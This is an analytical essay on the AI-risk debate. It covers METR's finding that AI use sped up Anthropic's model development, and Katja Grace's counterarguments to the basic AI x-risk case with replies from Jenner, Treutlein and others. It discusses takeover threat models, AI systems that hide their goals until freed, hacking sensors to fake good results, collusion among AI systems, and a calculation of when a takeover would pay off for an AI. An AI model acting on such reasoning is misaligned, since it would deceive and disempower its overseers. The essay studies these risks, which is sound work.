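In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause.

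METR's finding, if correct, supports Christiano's expectation that AI would speed up its own development while it was still fairly weak. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants and that research the models do entirely alone plays a smaller part. But outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Thomas adds in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that research methods, data and organization may have changed at the same time.

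Whether this was a jump depends partly on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the same rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out and show that progress is accelerating. Epoch's index, which covers public models from many companies, still fits a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026.

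The size of a measured speedup also depends on where the data is split. According to hugobowne's summary in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, when Anthropic looked for a bend in its own scores, the later slope ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier one across different split points.

### What each side can claim

Gradualists can point out that rivals caught up quickly. In January 2025, four months after o1-mini's release, DeepSeek-R1 became the first model from another company to beat it on Epoch's index. OpenAI had released the stronger o1 by then, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 in March. People feared jumps because a leader might get decades ahead, but the clearest candidate for a jump in recent AI gave OpenAI a lead of months. No later record-setting model was more than about two months ahead of the newer trend of 14 points a year.

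Those who expect a jump can reply that the trend was a poor guide to the next two years. Extending the line from GPT-4 through Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a best score of about 136 in June 2026, but the actual score was 162.5. One change in how companies train and run models was apparently enough to cause this gap. Another could do the same, and it wouldn't count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

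The two sides can also interpret AI's remaining weaknesses differently. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found no use for any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing.

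A gradualist would take this as a reason to expect slower change than the benchmarks suggest. But if people are still needed because AI has poor judgment, an AI that acquired good judgment could use many existing abilities at once. The benchmark trends can't show whether judgment will improve gradually, because most of the benchmarks measure work that requires little of it.

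## The gaps about AI goals and values, and the answers

The speed of AI progress affects how easily an AI could take control of the world, but not whether it would try to. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) questioned both whether AI systems could take control and whether they would try, starting with the goals they would have.

She described her post as a list of gaps that had occurred to her, not a review of the literature. She had pieced the argument together from some reading and many conversations with people worried about AI, and planned to read other people's versions later. She thought somebody might already have filled some of the gaps.

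### The basic case in full

By "superhuman" Grace meant somewhat more capable than the most capable human. With her reasons under each of its three steps, the basic case runs as follows:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one will probably be goal-directed.
   - Goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for example to businesses.
   - Training may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it.
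   - "Coherence arguments" suggest that a system with some goal-directedness will acquire more.
2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
   - Useful goals that wouldn't lead to extinction seem hard to find. Nobody knows how to point an AI at human goals, and most other goals give it a reason to control everything. Value may also be fragile, so that an AI with nearly human values would still create an almost worthless future.
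   - Goals that are useful for a while and deadly later seem easy to find. An AI with the sole aim of maximizing a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to harm society openly.
   - Even if people found an acceptable goal, they wouldn't know how to give it to an AI. There are theoretical reasons to expect training to produce some other goal, and a random goal is probably deadly.
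3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control from humans.
   - They might do it quickly, through extraordinary skill at technology and strategy or by repeatedly improving themselves.
   - They might do it gradually, by gaining power and resources faster than people can.

For each gap, Grace described what the world might look like if the gap matters. In one scenario, AI systems trade shares, direct traffic and try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast like good managers, but none builds nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because they weren't designed to behave that way.

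Readers can check her objections more easily by comparing the pictures with what AI systems go on to do. The pictures don't come with estimates of how likely each one is. Ege Erdil, who discussed the post in a recorded conversation, complained that when Grace wrote that something might not be true, he couldn't tell whether to give it a probability of 10 or 90 percent.

### Maximizers and pseudo-agents

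Grace's main objection to the first step is that "goal-directed" can mean several things, and only a strong version makes most goals deadly. The strongest and most precise version is a utility maximizer, which uses a utility function to score every possible outcome and always takes the action it expects to score highest. Almost anything in the universe could help raise the score, so for many utility functions it has a reason to control almost everything. Grace imagined one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes could in principle satisfy both, but the two people become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

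No physical system can be a perfect maximizer, because the calculations would be impossibly long. Grace used "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a perfect maximizer. A thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is a very weak pseudo-agent, and a better one might also open and close the windows. A much stronger pseudo-agent would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to maintain that temperature. People are somewhere between the thermostat and this system.

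Her example of a weak but useful pseudo-agent is a household robot that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough rules, it could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't discover new ways to tidy. It would also never try to become more like a maximizer, because none of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself.

A reader of the EA Forum copy of AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* objected that this robot would have trouble as soon as somebody stood in the hallway. Real surroundings are unpredictable, which puts pressure on designers to build more capable systems. But the reader also pointed out that factories had often solved the problem by reorganizing the work so that simple robot arms could do it, without needing a humanoid robot. This supports Grace's argument, at least for work that people can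 reorganize.

Buyers have a reason to want something closer to a maximizer, because they can give it an objective and let it do the planning, whereas with a tool someone has to work out and request each step. Grace thought this pressure had a limit. She argued that if a maximizer does terrible things whenever its goal is slightly wrong, milder versions will cause milder trouble for the same reason, and customers will notice. The most profitable system would therefore probably be well short of a maximizer. She added that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. One commenter replied that effective altruist employers in particular seem to like the second kind of staff.

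### Hard objectives and strange methods

AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein soon replied to each part of the post. They thought most of the gaps either had answers elsewhere or disappeared in a slightly different version of the argument, and they didn't claim any of their points was new.

Their version doesn't rely on utility maximizers. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, however it works inside. If an AI only suggests plans and people carry them out, the AI and the people together are the goal-directed system.

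Grace's tidying robot is goal-directed by this definition, but still harmless. Jenner and Treutlein agreed that an AI can drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. They thought the danger comes from the difficulty of the objective. For example, humanity has so far been unable to prevent all diseases, so an AI that reliably does so almost by definition has to find a new way. They argued that most ways of achieving very hard objectives include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. A safe way should exist too, but nobody knows how to make an AI keep to it.

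They also expected people to want harder and harder things from AI. An AI that places election advertisements extremely well might win an election without endangering anybody, but once the other party has one too, winning requires a better AI.

Jenner and Treutlein agreed with Grace that people won't build systems they know will end badly. But they thought people might not notice that things are getting worse, or methods for controlling AI might work until AI reaches some level of ability and then suddenly fail. They thought it quite likely that trial and error would stop working too soon, though they regarded this as an open disagreement.

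Jenner and Treutlein's reply fixes a weakness in the basic case, because it doesn't depend on AI systems resembling maximizers. But a reliable solution to an unsolved problem must be new, and it need not be dangerous. For example, smallpox was the first human disease people eradicated, and they did it by vaccinating and tracking cases. Even if most possible solutions are dangerous, the one an AI chooses depends on how it searches and what its training rewarded. Jenner and Treutlein cite as evidence the unintended side effects that training already produces, which they expect to become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. The argument is also somewhat weaker when the system includes people, since they can refuse to carry out a step they recognize as dangerous.

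Another commenter agreed that advanced AI wouldn't necessarily have a zealous drive to control everything, but pointed out that the more groups build it, the more likely one of them is to build one that does. The other AI systems would then have to stop it. This is a problem for the argument that those systems are safe because they don't plan far ahead, since they would need a great deal of foresight to defeat one that does.

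### How strong the pressure is

Coherence arguments start from the fact that anyone with inconsistent preferences can lose out by their own standards. In Grace's example, somebody prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. They will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one they like better. Starting with a banana, they pay for an apple, then a pear, then an orange, and finally swap the orange for a banana at no charge. They end up with a banana again, but three pennies poorer. An AI that noticed such an inconsistency in its own preferences would have a reason to change them, and enough of these changes might turn it into a utility maximizer.

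Grace doubted that the changes had to lead there. The fruit lover might notice the trouble with oranges and pears and decide to like them equally, which leaves the loop in place. Her example ends at that point, but one can continue it. The loop now costs two pennies instead of three. If the person then decides to like pears and apples equally, and then apples and bananas, the loop disappears, but only because they no longer care which fruit they get.

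A forum writer who accepted the basic case answered that the individual steps don't matter, because an AI that could rewrite itself would take many of them quickly and stop only when it found nothing left to fix. It would then also look coherent to people, since it would be smarter than they are. This is a good reason to expect a self-improving AI to end up consistent, but a consistent AI needn't want to control the universe. A person who is indifferent between all fruit, for example, is perfectly consistent. The writer also accepted that coherence would matter less if many moderately goal-directed AI systems created their successors gradually, because economic demands for trust and reliability would shape the successors too.

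Grace's second objection to the first step is that these pressures have limited strength, and that disaster requires some minimum amount of goal-directedness. Unless somebody investigates both, nobody can say whether the pressures will cause a disaster within a particular time. She describes a world where this matters, in which people mostly want systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. In that world, companies can easily build such systems, and training has never produced an agent by surprise.

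Jenner and Treutlein treated this gap as a question about how hard it would be to make the world permanently safe, for example by preventing everyone else from building an AI that destroys it. They thought any objective that would achieve this was so hard that an AI's plans for it would be catastrophic by default, but they admitted relying on "fuzzy intuitions". The gap remains open because their answer replaces one unmeasured quantity with another.

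### How close is close enough

Grace's first objection to the second step was that an AI's values don't need to be perfect. People differ about what matters, and arguably still would however long they thought about it. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. Human values therefore cover a range, and a future run by an AI with values in that range would be no worse, on average, than one run by some other human. A wider range of values is harmless as long as whoever holds them benefits from behaving well, which is why particularly evil people mostly don't do anything too objectionable. Grace expected this second range to be smaller for very capable AI, but not to disappear.

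Jenner and Treutlein agreed that some errors are harmless, and the reason is easy to show. Let U(s) be how good an outcome s really is and V(s) the score an AI gives it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If u is the best outcome and v is the one the AI scores highest, then

U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best.

But this works only if the AI's score is nearly right for every outcome. Jenner and Treutlein expected training to produce a score that is nearly right in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. For example, if people reward results that look good, an AI might get the highest reward by hacking all the sensors they use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If an AI scores 999,999 outcomes correctly but gives the top score to one disaster, its average error is tiny,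 but it will still choose the disaster if it can bring it about.

Grace had said she didn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She could imagine an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that valued satisfaction a little too much compared with joy, but she couldn't see why either would be an absolute disaster. The example of the hacked sensors shows that being close to human values most of the time isn't enough. It is only a partial answer to her, though, because the error is small on average but enormous in the cases that matter.

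Erdil disliked using a single number for the distance between two sets of values. Ronny Fernandez, the other speaker in the recorded conversation, suggested measuring how much worse the world would be by one person's standards if another person's values shaped all of it. Both expected the difference to be very large even between their own values. This gives Grace some support, since it suggests that people whose values are far apart can get along, though they do so partly because none of them can reshape the whole world.

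Grace next argued that an AI trained to have human-like goals may end up with goals very close to ours. She gave two reasons why the remaining difference might be large. Training might use too few examples, which more data would help with. Or it might accidentally create a system with quite different goals that understands its situation and pretends to share ours until people set it free, in which case the difference could be almost any size. If developers avoid creating such a system, she thought, the difference could plausibly be very small. She added that people also learn their values partly from examples, and that developers could probably make an AI's training more accurate than a human upbringing.

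Jenner and Treutlein worried less about having too few examples than about having no reward that reliably measures what people want. Even if an AI could predict perfectly which of two results people would say they preferred, choosing whatever scored highest on that prediction would be unsafe, because people can be wrong about what is happening. They also pointed out that Grace hadn't argued against the possibility of a system that hides its goals. They thought hidden goals would probably be a big problem without specific countermeasures, and they weren't sure how hard those would be to find. Grace's optimism about d therefore depends on avoiding a problem she described without showing how to avoid it.

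### The face analogy

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, because leaving out one part of it could ruin the future. For example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Grace replied that human faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But the website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows computer-generated portraits, almost never produces a face that odd. She included eight of its faces without picking the best ones, and admitted that she had once seen one made of neon green goo.

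Somebody listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace thought a system that learns from many examples was unlikely to make that kind of mistake. She suspected that people had remembered Yudkowsky's conclusion and never revised it after deep learning arrived.

Fernandez asked Soares on Twitter what he thought of the post. Soares replied, "Wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human." He later explained that an AI can work out what a face is, but when asked for the most face-like thing possible, it produces something that isn't much like a human face.

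The website's method helps to explain what he meant. Its developers trained two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those pictures from real photographs by scoring how real they look. The generator learns to draw convincing faces, but anybody who searches all possible pictures for the one with the highest score is likely to find something that looks nothing like a person.

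One commenter thought Soares was confused, and that a more natural way to get the most face-like picture is to give the generator its most probable input, by setting all the random numbers to zero. The commenter posted a picture made this way with a similar program and described it as a perfectly normal human face.

Another answered that this was the wrong test. Somebody who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one, which for a language model may be a single word. An AI that tries to make the world as good as possible is also looking for the highest score, so its standard of goodness has to stay reliable when the AI searches hard for high-scoring options.

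Grace's defenders replied that people don't use image programs that way and have no reason to make the picture that worried Soares. Newer programs, called diffusion models, can combine knowledge of what pictures usually look like with a score for how well a picture fits the request. People use both because using the score alone gives nightmarish results. One defender expected advanced AI to plan in much the same way, by coming up with realistic plans and favouring the good ones.

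A critic replied that people avoid searching for the highest-scoring face because they know it would fail, and that this failure was the point. The combined method also has a drawback, because it keeps results realistic by keeping them typical. That hardly matters for portraits, but people would want a very capable AI to do things nobody has done before, and an AI that stays close to familiar plans can't do them. Another critic predicted that a program trained on every kind of picture except faces would find it very hard to produce a normal face, even with a face detector to guide it. The defender of diffusion models gave some evidence of the trade-off, mentioning that in planning programs of this kind, giving the score more weight leads to plans that score higher but are less realistic.

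Others questioned whether an AI would search for whatever its own judgment would rate highest. People want good relationships, but they don't search for the one that would most strongly trigger their idea of a good relationship. One commenter suspected that the picture that most strongly activates a person's face recognition would look monstrous too. If so, people can recognize faces even though their standard for a face would fail in an unlimited search, and an AI might be able to act on human values with a similarly flawed standard.

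Commenters then discussed whether anyone had ever doubted that AI would learn human values. One frustrated commenter said he had spent a decade explaining that an AI would know what people care about but wouldn't care itself. Bensinger had made this point years earlier in *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky writing in 2008 that the real problem was "one of communication", because no training data could fully define ideas such as "good". The first commenter accepted that this was better evidence for Grace's side, and that the AI of 2022 had probably surprised Yudkowsky by learning fuzzy human concepts so well. But he still expected AI to understand goodness properly only after people had lost the ability to change its goals.

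Erdil and Fernandez made the most progress. Fernandez had thought the part about values was the best in the post, while Erdil thought it was among the weakest, even though he was less worried about AI than Grace. Erdil pointed out that if the face-generating website produces one terrible face in a million, no harm is done and the developers can fix the problem, but a low error rate isn't enough if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

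While talking, they also found an important difference between faces and values, which Fernandez later credited to Erdil. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but they are much worse at judging whether a plan or a state of the world is good. An AI that learns from their judgments will learn what looks good to them, including some things that are terrible. A reader of Grace's original post had similarly suggested that AI makes so few mistakes with faces because its work is easy to check.

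Grace was right that a system that learns from many examples is unlikely to leave out a major part of human values merely because nobody listed it. Soares's one-line reply was weak, because it depends on what "most face-like" means, and designers can choose not to search for the highest score. But her critics had the stronger case in the larger dispute. Grace used the faces to suggest that an AI could carry out human values as well as it draws portraits, and Erdil's comparison shows why good portraits are poor evidence of that. Keeping an AI close to familiar plans may well make it safer, but developers would have to accept a less useful AI.

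### Short-term goals

Even an AI with bad goals has little reason to take over the universe if it cares only about the near future. In Grace's example, a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so companies may have little reason to train AI with very long-term goals. She also wasn't sure that training for short-term goals would produce long-term ones by accident. She pictured a world like today's "but with cleverer short-termism."

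The forum writer who had defended the coherence arguments doubted that a short-sighted AI would stay short-sighted if it could rewrite itself. Something useful for its short-term goals could gradually become a long-term goal in its own right. The writer thought short-sighted AI might be a useful safety tool, but would be surprised if it kept people safe without anyone planning for it.

Jenner and Treutlein replied that people do have goals that span more than a century and would try to build AI that looks that far ahead. They also thought goals covering only a few years could be dangerous enough. They expected that an AI able to take over the world could do it in less than a year, so taking over might be the most natural way to get whatever it wanted in the next few years.

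Their second answer depends on how long a takeover takes. Suppose an AI cares 20 percent less about results for each year it has to wait. If taking over the world takes one year, the rewards keep 80 percent of their value to the AI. If it takes ten years, they keep about 11 percent, and if it takes thirty, about 0.1 percent. The same AI could have a strong motive to seize power if that takes one year, but almost none if it takes thirty.

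## The gaps about AI power, and the answers

An AI with terrible goals can cause a catastrophe only if it can act on them. The last step of the basic case is that superhuman AI will be able to. Nine of Grace's sixteen gaps concern this step, and one more is an objection to the whole argument.

Most of Grace's doubts are about AI only slightly more capable than the best human. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity. Both could be right, because a harmless system may have a dangerous successor.

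### One clever mind against a society

Introductions to AI risk often say that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI will dominate humans. Grace thought this overstated how much individual intelligence matters. She compared Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in modern America. Fetching water might take Alice all day, while Bob can have drinks sent from other continents. Bob's advantage comes from what earlier people discovered and passed on, and from the banks and communication networks that let huge numbers of people cooperate. Grace added that geniuses live much like everyone else in their own society.

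If Katja Grace is right, an AI slightly cleverer than any person won't outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Anyone who expects a mildly superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself would therefore be wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

A footnote in her post gives an exception. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, and nobody can solve a ten. More mathematicians won't help, so the first AI to solve a ten overtakes all of humanity at that task, even though it is only slightly better than the best human. How much this weakens her argument depends on how much important work is like that.

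Grace's best guess was that AI systems would easily beat humans at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating. A reader of her page added that an AI can work with copies of itself and thinks much faster than a person. The factor of 100,000 could therefore disappear once a developer runs 100,000 copies, if they contribute as much as that many different people. They might contribute less, since copies of one system are likely to have the same blind spots.

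The more durable part of this gap is about what people allow AI systems to do. Bob's power depends on his job, his property and his rights as a citizen, and AI systems may have none of these. If they sell their work like everyone else but their owners keep the money, they won't get richer by being useful. Grace saw one small way they could still benefit from their work, since an AI that writes advertisements might word them to further its own goals as well as the client's.

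The forum writer who had defended the coherence arguments thought such restrictions would be very hard to maintain. Governments would have to stop AI systems from holding wealth, including cryptocurrency, and detect any powerful person whom an AI had blackmailed or won over. Anyone who broke the rules would profit, so enforcement would have to be harsh and global. Even in Grace's own picture of a world where restrictions work, eloquent AI systems claim to be a suffering minority and constantly tempt people to hand them power. They fail mainly because people widely understand what they are after.

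### Tools, trust and headroom

People will also have AI tools. Grace pointed out that an AI that made art independently would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps only slightly faster than an artist using an image generator in late 2022. If people always have tools about as capable as the independent systems, those systems may never get far ahead of people on important tasks.

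She thought independent systems would keep some advantages. It might be impossible to build an equivalent tool, and a system with information about the final goal can make better choices along the way than a tool that handles one part of the job. Built-in abilities are also easier to use than separate tools, but she thought this mattered mainly for quick, minor tasks. For example, people who are good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to use a calculator.

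The calculator example works because fetching the calculator takes a tiny share of the time. As tools improve, the person's share of the time grows. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and tools can do 90 days of the work 100 times faster. A person with those tools finishes in 10.9 days. An AI that does all of the work 100 times faster finishes in one day. The reader who had mentioned copies similarly argued that a human would be a "third wheel" among AI systems improving one another.

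Grace argued that a smaller gap in ability between AI and people with tools would make the loss of control slower and easier to offset, for example by subsidizing human involvement. She didn't claim that people with tools would win. Distrust would also help, because an AI whose goals are slightly wrong does its job less well, and even one with the right goals is risky to employ if nobody can check them. Employers might therefore prefer people with simpler tools where trust matters. She accepted that a big enough advantage would outweigh this, and competition would make it harder for any one employer to keep choosing people.

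She used "headroom" to mean how much better than humans anything could be at a task. Nothing can beat the best humans at tic-tac-toe, and if forks are already 95 percent as good as they can be, no AI can make one twice as good. Hard tasks can also lack headroom. The weather is chaotic, so AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people can. She guessed that there is a lot of headroom overall, partly because people do some things very inefficiently. For instance, she seems to rely on her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics.

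Jenner and Treutlein answered that the argument for existential risk doesn't depend on headroom in most tasks. It requires that some valuable tasks reward better AI, so that people keep building it, and that AI become better at taking over the world than people are at preventing it. They considered both very likely.

Grace's list partly supports them, since it includes competitive tasks among those with plenty of headroom. In such tasks, one side can always gain by being a little better than the other. She expected the effects to cancel out when both sides have AI, as when incredible virtual prosecutors face incredible virtual defence attorneys. That is plausible in a courtroom where each lawyer really works for the client, but in a struggle between people and AI, it assumes that the people's AI is on their side.

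### What intelligence can win

Money, allies and a good reputation also bring power, and Grace knew of no reason to think that intelligence eventually outweighs them all. She pointed out that elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. Among humans, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She also noticed that many of the people who become very successful through their minds are writers, comedians and others who display their cleverness. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, she would expect people who use it to make decisions to do at least as well as those who display it.

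One reply is that humans are too similar for differences between them to reveal much. Grace answered with the example of chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart. An amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points better than somebody moving at random, according to guesses on a chess website. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't match the world champion until 1997.

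The chess figures are decent evidence that human ability covers a wide range, at least in some skills, and that AI can take decades to cross it. The income figures are less relevant because they compare people who all need sleep, think at about the same speed and can't be copied, while the worry is about systems without those limits. The example of elephants and gnats doesn't help much either, since they hardly compete for anything. One reader of the post noted that humans aren't perfect maximizers either, yet have wiped out many species and killed other human groups.

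An AI that could take over might still have better ways to pursue its goals. Grace used her own wish for a good romance as an example. Ruling the universe might help, but it would take far too much effort to be worth considering. She thought the same was true of nearly every human goal. Conquest would probably be easier for an AI, but she asked whether it would be so much easier that it went from laughable to obviously the best option. In her scenario for this gap, an AI tries to maximize Amazon's market share within the law, everybody buys too much, and killing all humans never looks like the best strategy.

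A simple calculation shows what her argument depends on. Let complete control be worth 1 to an AI, a failed attempt 0, and carrying on lawfully w. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, the AI gains by trying only when

p > w

An AI that can get 90 percent of what it wants lawfully needs better than a 90 percent chance of success for a takeover to be worthwhile. But if its goal can use everything in the universe, its lawful share might be worth a billionth of the total, and a very small chance would be enough. Grace's examples are of the first kind, while the second kind includes utility maximizers that always want more resources. An AI's chance of success also rises as it becomes more capable, so an AI with good reason to behave this year may have less reason later, unless the share it can get lawfully rises too.

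The forum writer objected that this gap protects people only if no superintelligent system with goals aims to shape the distant future. That condition is too strict, because systems without that aim might stop one that has it, but everyone's safety would then depend on their doing so.

### A threshold that moves

Whether AI systems can take over also depends on how much thinking they do together. Grace said that AI slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, while AI as capable as a million of today's civilizations probably could. Only part of that thinking would come from goal-directed systems, and those systems would use only part of theirs for their own ends. In an invented example, if AI does a tenth of the world's mental work, goal-directed systems do a fifth of that, and a twentieth of their effort goes into gaining power, then their efforts to gain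 power make up a thousandth of the world's mental work. Grace complained that nobody had measured the real fractions.

Jenner and Treutlein responded to these gaps with one general argument. They expected people to want AI to do harder and harder tasks, and argued that these tasks would eventually be harder than disempowering humanity. If nobody has learned to control AI by then, in their view, it makes little difference that earlier systems were too weak, too few or too poor.

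A commenter on their reply agreed that some sufficiently capable AI could take over the world of 2022, but argued that by the time such an AI exists, people will have other AI systems to help them and more experience controlling AI. The commenter compared AI with soldiers. Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 men, and a much smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire. The same threshold reasoning would imply that weapons will eventually become so good that one soldier could conquer the world. Yet no soldier today can seize even a small city alone, because everyone else has better weapons too.

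One of the two authors agreed that their reply hadn't dealt with this well. He expected AI to improve much faster than people improve at handling it, so the outcome would depend on whether people could use AI to keep other AI in check. He thought nobody yet knew how to make the proposed methods work well enough, and had no strong view on whether anyone could.

The commenter thought the crux was whether AI systems would collude against people by default. AI systems have a lot in common, especially if they are copies of one another, but coordination is difficult, particularly in secret. Soldiers who plan a coup, for example, have to trust people who are breaking their own promises to the state, and many coups fail for that reason. Making AI more cooperative could therefore make people safer or less safe, depending on whether it cooperates with them or with other AI systems.

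The author thought collusion would become pretty likely at some point, but had two other worries. First, if takeoff is fast, AI systems won't remain within human institutions for long, so someone who gives a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance can give AI systems at most a 70 percent chance of remaining within them. Second, AI could take control without colluding or openly breaking the law. People would still own the economy on paper, but it would become harder and harder for them to get the results they wanted, perhaps without their noticing.

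The commenter wasn't sure that this was worse than the present. Companies and governments already outwit people fairly often, yet most of us are still better off than we would be in the Stone Age. The author answered that this could change as AI gets better at pursuing rough substitutes for what people want. Advertising, for example, might help customers up to a point and then do irreparable damage once it becomes superhumanly persuasive. AI that filters advertisements and writes honest reviews might restore the balance, but neither claimed to know whether it would.

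The commenter's objection succeeds against any argument that assumes the threshold is fixed. The remaining question is whether AI's ability to take over will outpace everyone's ability to prevent it, and AI is likely to do much of the work on both sides. Measuring how capable AI has become doesn't show which side is ahead.

### Whether slow progress is safe

Another commenter thought the two sides were arguing about different claims. The commenter thought Grace's post gave good arguments that things will go fine if takeoff is slow, but that Jenner and Treutlein had taken her to be arguing that things will go fine if AI never becomes dangerously capable. In the commenter's view, they had refuted the claim about AI never becoming dangerously capable but hadn't done quite enough to refute the one about slow takeoff.

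The authors replied that they hadn't read Grace as making the first claim, or they would have said more about it. They saw reasons in her post to expect slow progress, but no arguments that slow progress would be enough. The commenter then conceded that the post wasn't really about this, but thought that reading it this way led to more interesting disagreements.

Grace does sketch an argument. She writes that a long period with only a little advanced AI would probably prevent immediate death and improve people's chances of controlling a slow grab for power. In one of her scenarios, it takes several decades for AI to be doing most of the world's thinking, and by then humanity has had a lot of practice dealing with its attempts to gain power. But she doesn't explain why that practice would work on much more capable systems. Elsewhere she acknowledges that AI might take power in the long run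 if nothing else changes.

Slow progress is most useful against mistakes people can see. An AI that hasn't had enough examples to learn what people want will make visible errors, and its developers can hold it back and train it further. One author worried less about this problem for that reason. He thought extra time was much less useful against deception, or against training AI to produce results that merely look good. An AI that behaves well until it can win gives no warning, however long that takes. Another participant in the discussion thought AI would deceive people by default unless researchers learned to see inside it well enough to detect this. That person was hardly reassured by the fairly slow takeoff they expected.

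People may also see a problem without fixing it. The commenter who had separated the two claims thought that people already couldn't tell whether a model had the right goals, and that this wouldn't stop them from deploying it. By contrast, the four optimistic researchers AI Impacts had interviewed earlier, including Shah and Christiano, thought the wider field would try to solve a problem as evidence of it accumulated.

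It also matters how the danger changes over time. Jenner and Treutlein had asked whether the world would ever reach a permanently secure state, and had set aside the question of when. The commenter replied that it needn't reach one if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If r₁ is the risk in the first dangerous year, r₂ the risk in the second, and so on, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

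With a constant risk of 2 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 13 percent, and it approaches zero over longer periods. If the risk starts at 2 percent and halves every year, the chance of surviving forever is about 96 percent. One of the authors agreed that this was a weakness in the argument.

Slow progress therefore only delays the danger if the yearly risk stays the same once AI is capable enough, but it brings lasting safety if people use the time to reduce that risk. Jenner and Treutlein's main claim is that AI development would probably end in catastrophe eventually without big advances in controlling AI. Such advances are the main thing extra time could provide, so their claim assumes that people don't use the time to reduce the risk. It is therefore compatible with Grace's conclusion that the risk is a reasonable concern, but that she didn't see how anyone could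 think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

The strongest reason for pessimism is that the worst problems may stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. But slow progress would give researchers more time to look for hidden problems in weaker systems. This improves the odds, but how much depends on how well their methods carry over to stronger AI.

### The intelligence explosion as a crux

The forum writer went through Grace's gaps to see which could change their mind, and concluded that many of them depend on whether there will be an intelligence explosion. People who expect one think the dangerous AI will have redesigned itself many times. They think such an AI is likely to pursue its goals consistently, and to push so hard that small flaws in those goals become disastrous. They also expect human researchers to soon contribute almost nothing, so it matters less that people have tools,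 or that AI starts out as a small part of the world's workforce.

The writer dismissed the idea that AI might speed up research only modestly. How fast computer chips improve depends on how fast human engineers think, and the writer imagined AI that reasons as well as a person but 100 times faster. In the writer's view, any model of the feedback loop gives either stagnation or explosive growth, never just slightly faster growth.

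The mathematics of feedback loops nearly supports this, but a loop slightly too strong for steady growth can still take decades to produce runaway growth, or run short of computer chips first. Grace had said that identifying a feedback loop doesn't show how fast it runs, and the essay doesn't say how fast this one would run.

The essay also responds to Grace's picture of AI as a tiny share of the world's thinking. It says that in that case superintelligence has not arrived yet. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't show that the period before superintelligence will be short, and Grace thought a long one would help.

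Whether there will be an intelligence explosion is a crux for the gaps about tools, the amount of AI labour and the speed of growth. It matters less for the gaps about trust and legal rights, because AI could gradually take control of an economy without an explosion. Jenner and Treutlein's argument doesn't depend on one either.

Grace's last gap about power was that words such as "control" and "alignment" are vague, so the worry might turn out to be confused. She compared it to the "population bomb", the prediction that population growth would cause mass starvation. The forum writer replied that the prediction had correctly listed the possibilities, which were slower population growth, more food production, or famines, but had misjudged which would happen. This is a good answer to a weak objection, and Grace herself guessed that more thought would clear up the vagueness without harming the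 argument.

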